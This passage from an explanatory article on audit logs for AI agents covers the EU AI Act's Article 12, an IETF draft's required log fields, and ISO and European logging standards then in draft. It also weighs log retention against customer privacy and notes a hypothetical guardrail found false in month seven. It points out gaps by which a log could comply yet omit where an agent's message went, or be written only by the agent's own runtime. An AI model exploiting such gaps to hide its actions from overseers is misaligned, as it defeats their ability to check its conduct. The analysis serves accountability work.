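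Article 12 doesn't require anyone to protect the logs against tampering (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). Zhao adds that it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim, or who should write them. A company could therefore satisfy Article 12 with a log that only the agent's runtime writes.

Technical standards may go further. The IETF working group's draft on agent identity requires tamper-evident audit records and lists seven minimum fields for them, including the action the agent requested. But Zhao points out that the fields leave out details such as an email's recipient, so a log could comply without showing where a message went. The draft is unfinished and creates no legal duty. In September 2026, an international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft, and a European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval.

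Keeping logs for six months may not be enough for an investigation. If the billing company discovers in month seven that its guardrail was false from the start, the records of the earliest requests may be gone. Keeping every log forever would also be a problem, because logs can contain customers' data. Crosby and Wallach's design lets a log server delete old events under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing else. The company could therefore discard routine messages after six months and keep its deployment records for years.
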